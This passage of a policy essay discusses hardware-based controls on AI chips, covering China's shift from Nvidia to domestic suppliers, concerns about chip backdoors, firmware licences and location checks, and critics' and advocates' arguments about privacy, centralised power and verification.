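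Chinese buyers have since moved towards domestic chips. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei and other local companies were overtaking Nvidia in China. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported that Chinese companies had more than half of the Chinese market by July, though Nvidia still led in chips for training frontier models.

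The fear of backdoors may have contributed, but it is hard to separate from other causes. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) attributes the change to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. The United States had blocked H20 sales in April 2025, which gave Chinese companies a good reason to look for other suppliers whatever they believed about backdoors.

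If a company replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, for whatever reason, no American licence or location check will apply to the new ones. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may end before the strongest controls are ready.

### Heim's doubts and the advocates' answers

Lennart Heim is a prominent supporter of governing AI through computing power, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari notes. In separate work also cited by Ansari, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that centralising control of computing power could entrench existing inequalities of power.

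Advocates have a reasonable answer on privacy, but it doesn't resolve the concern about centralised power. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that chips could produce reliable evidence about AI development, and enforce some limits, while preserving privacy. A developer could prove it had followed a rule without handing over its model or data. However, a system that reveals nothing about its users can still refuse them a licence.

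CNAS responds to doubts about the controls' security by proposing to introduce them in stages. Early firmware licences would be an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, and regulators would rely on the controls in more hostile settings only after further testing. CNAS also proposes a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips' security. Staging is sensible for new exports, but a chip sold during an early stage could be seized years later with only its early protection.

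The controls could also keep markets open. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably locate chips and disable smuggled ones, it might not need to restrict sales to more countries. A buyer in such a country might well prefer a chip with such controls to no chip, but China's reaction to the H20 suggests that a buyer with a domestic alternative might not.

O'Gara and colleagues also argue for starting research now, because hardware takes years to develop and governments can decide later whether to use it. CNAS similarly says that governments need not use the features as soon as they are in the chips. This makes sense as preparation, but it would do little to reassure a foreign buyer, whose chip would contain an unused lock that another government could later activate.

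The flexHEG proposals call for open-source hardware that anyone can audit, and Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. A buyer could use both methods to check that a lock did only what the vendor had described, but would still have to trust whoever held the key.
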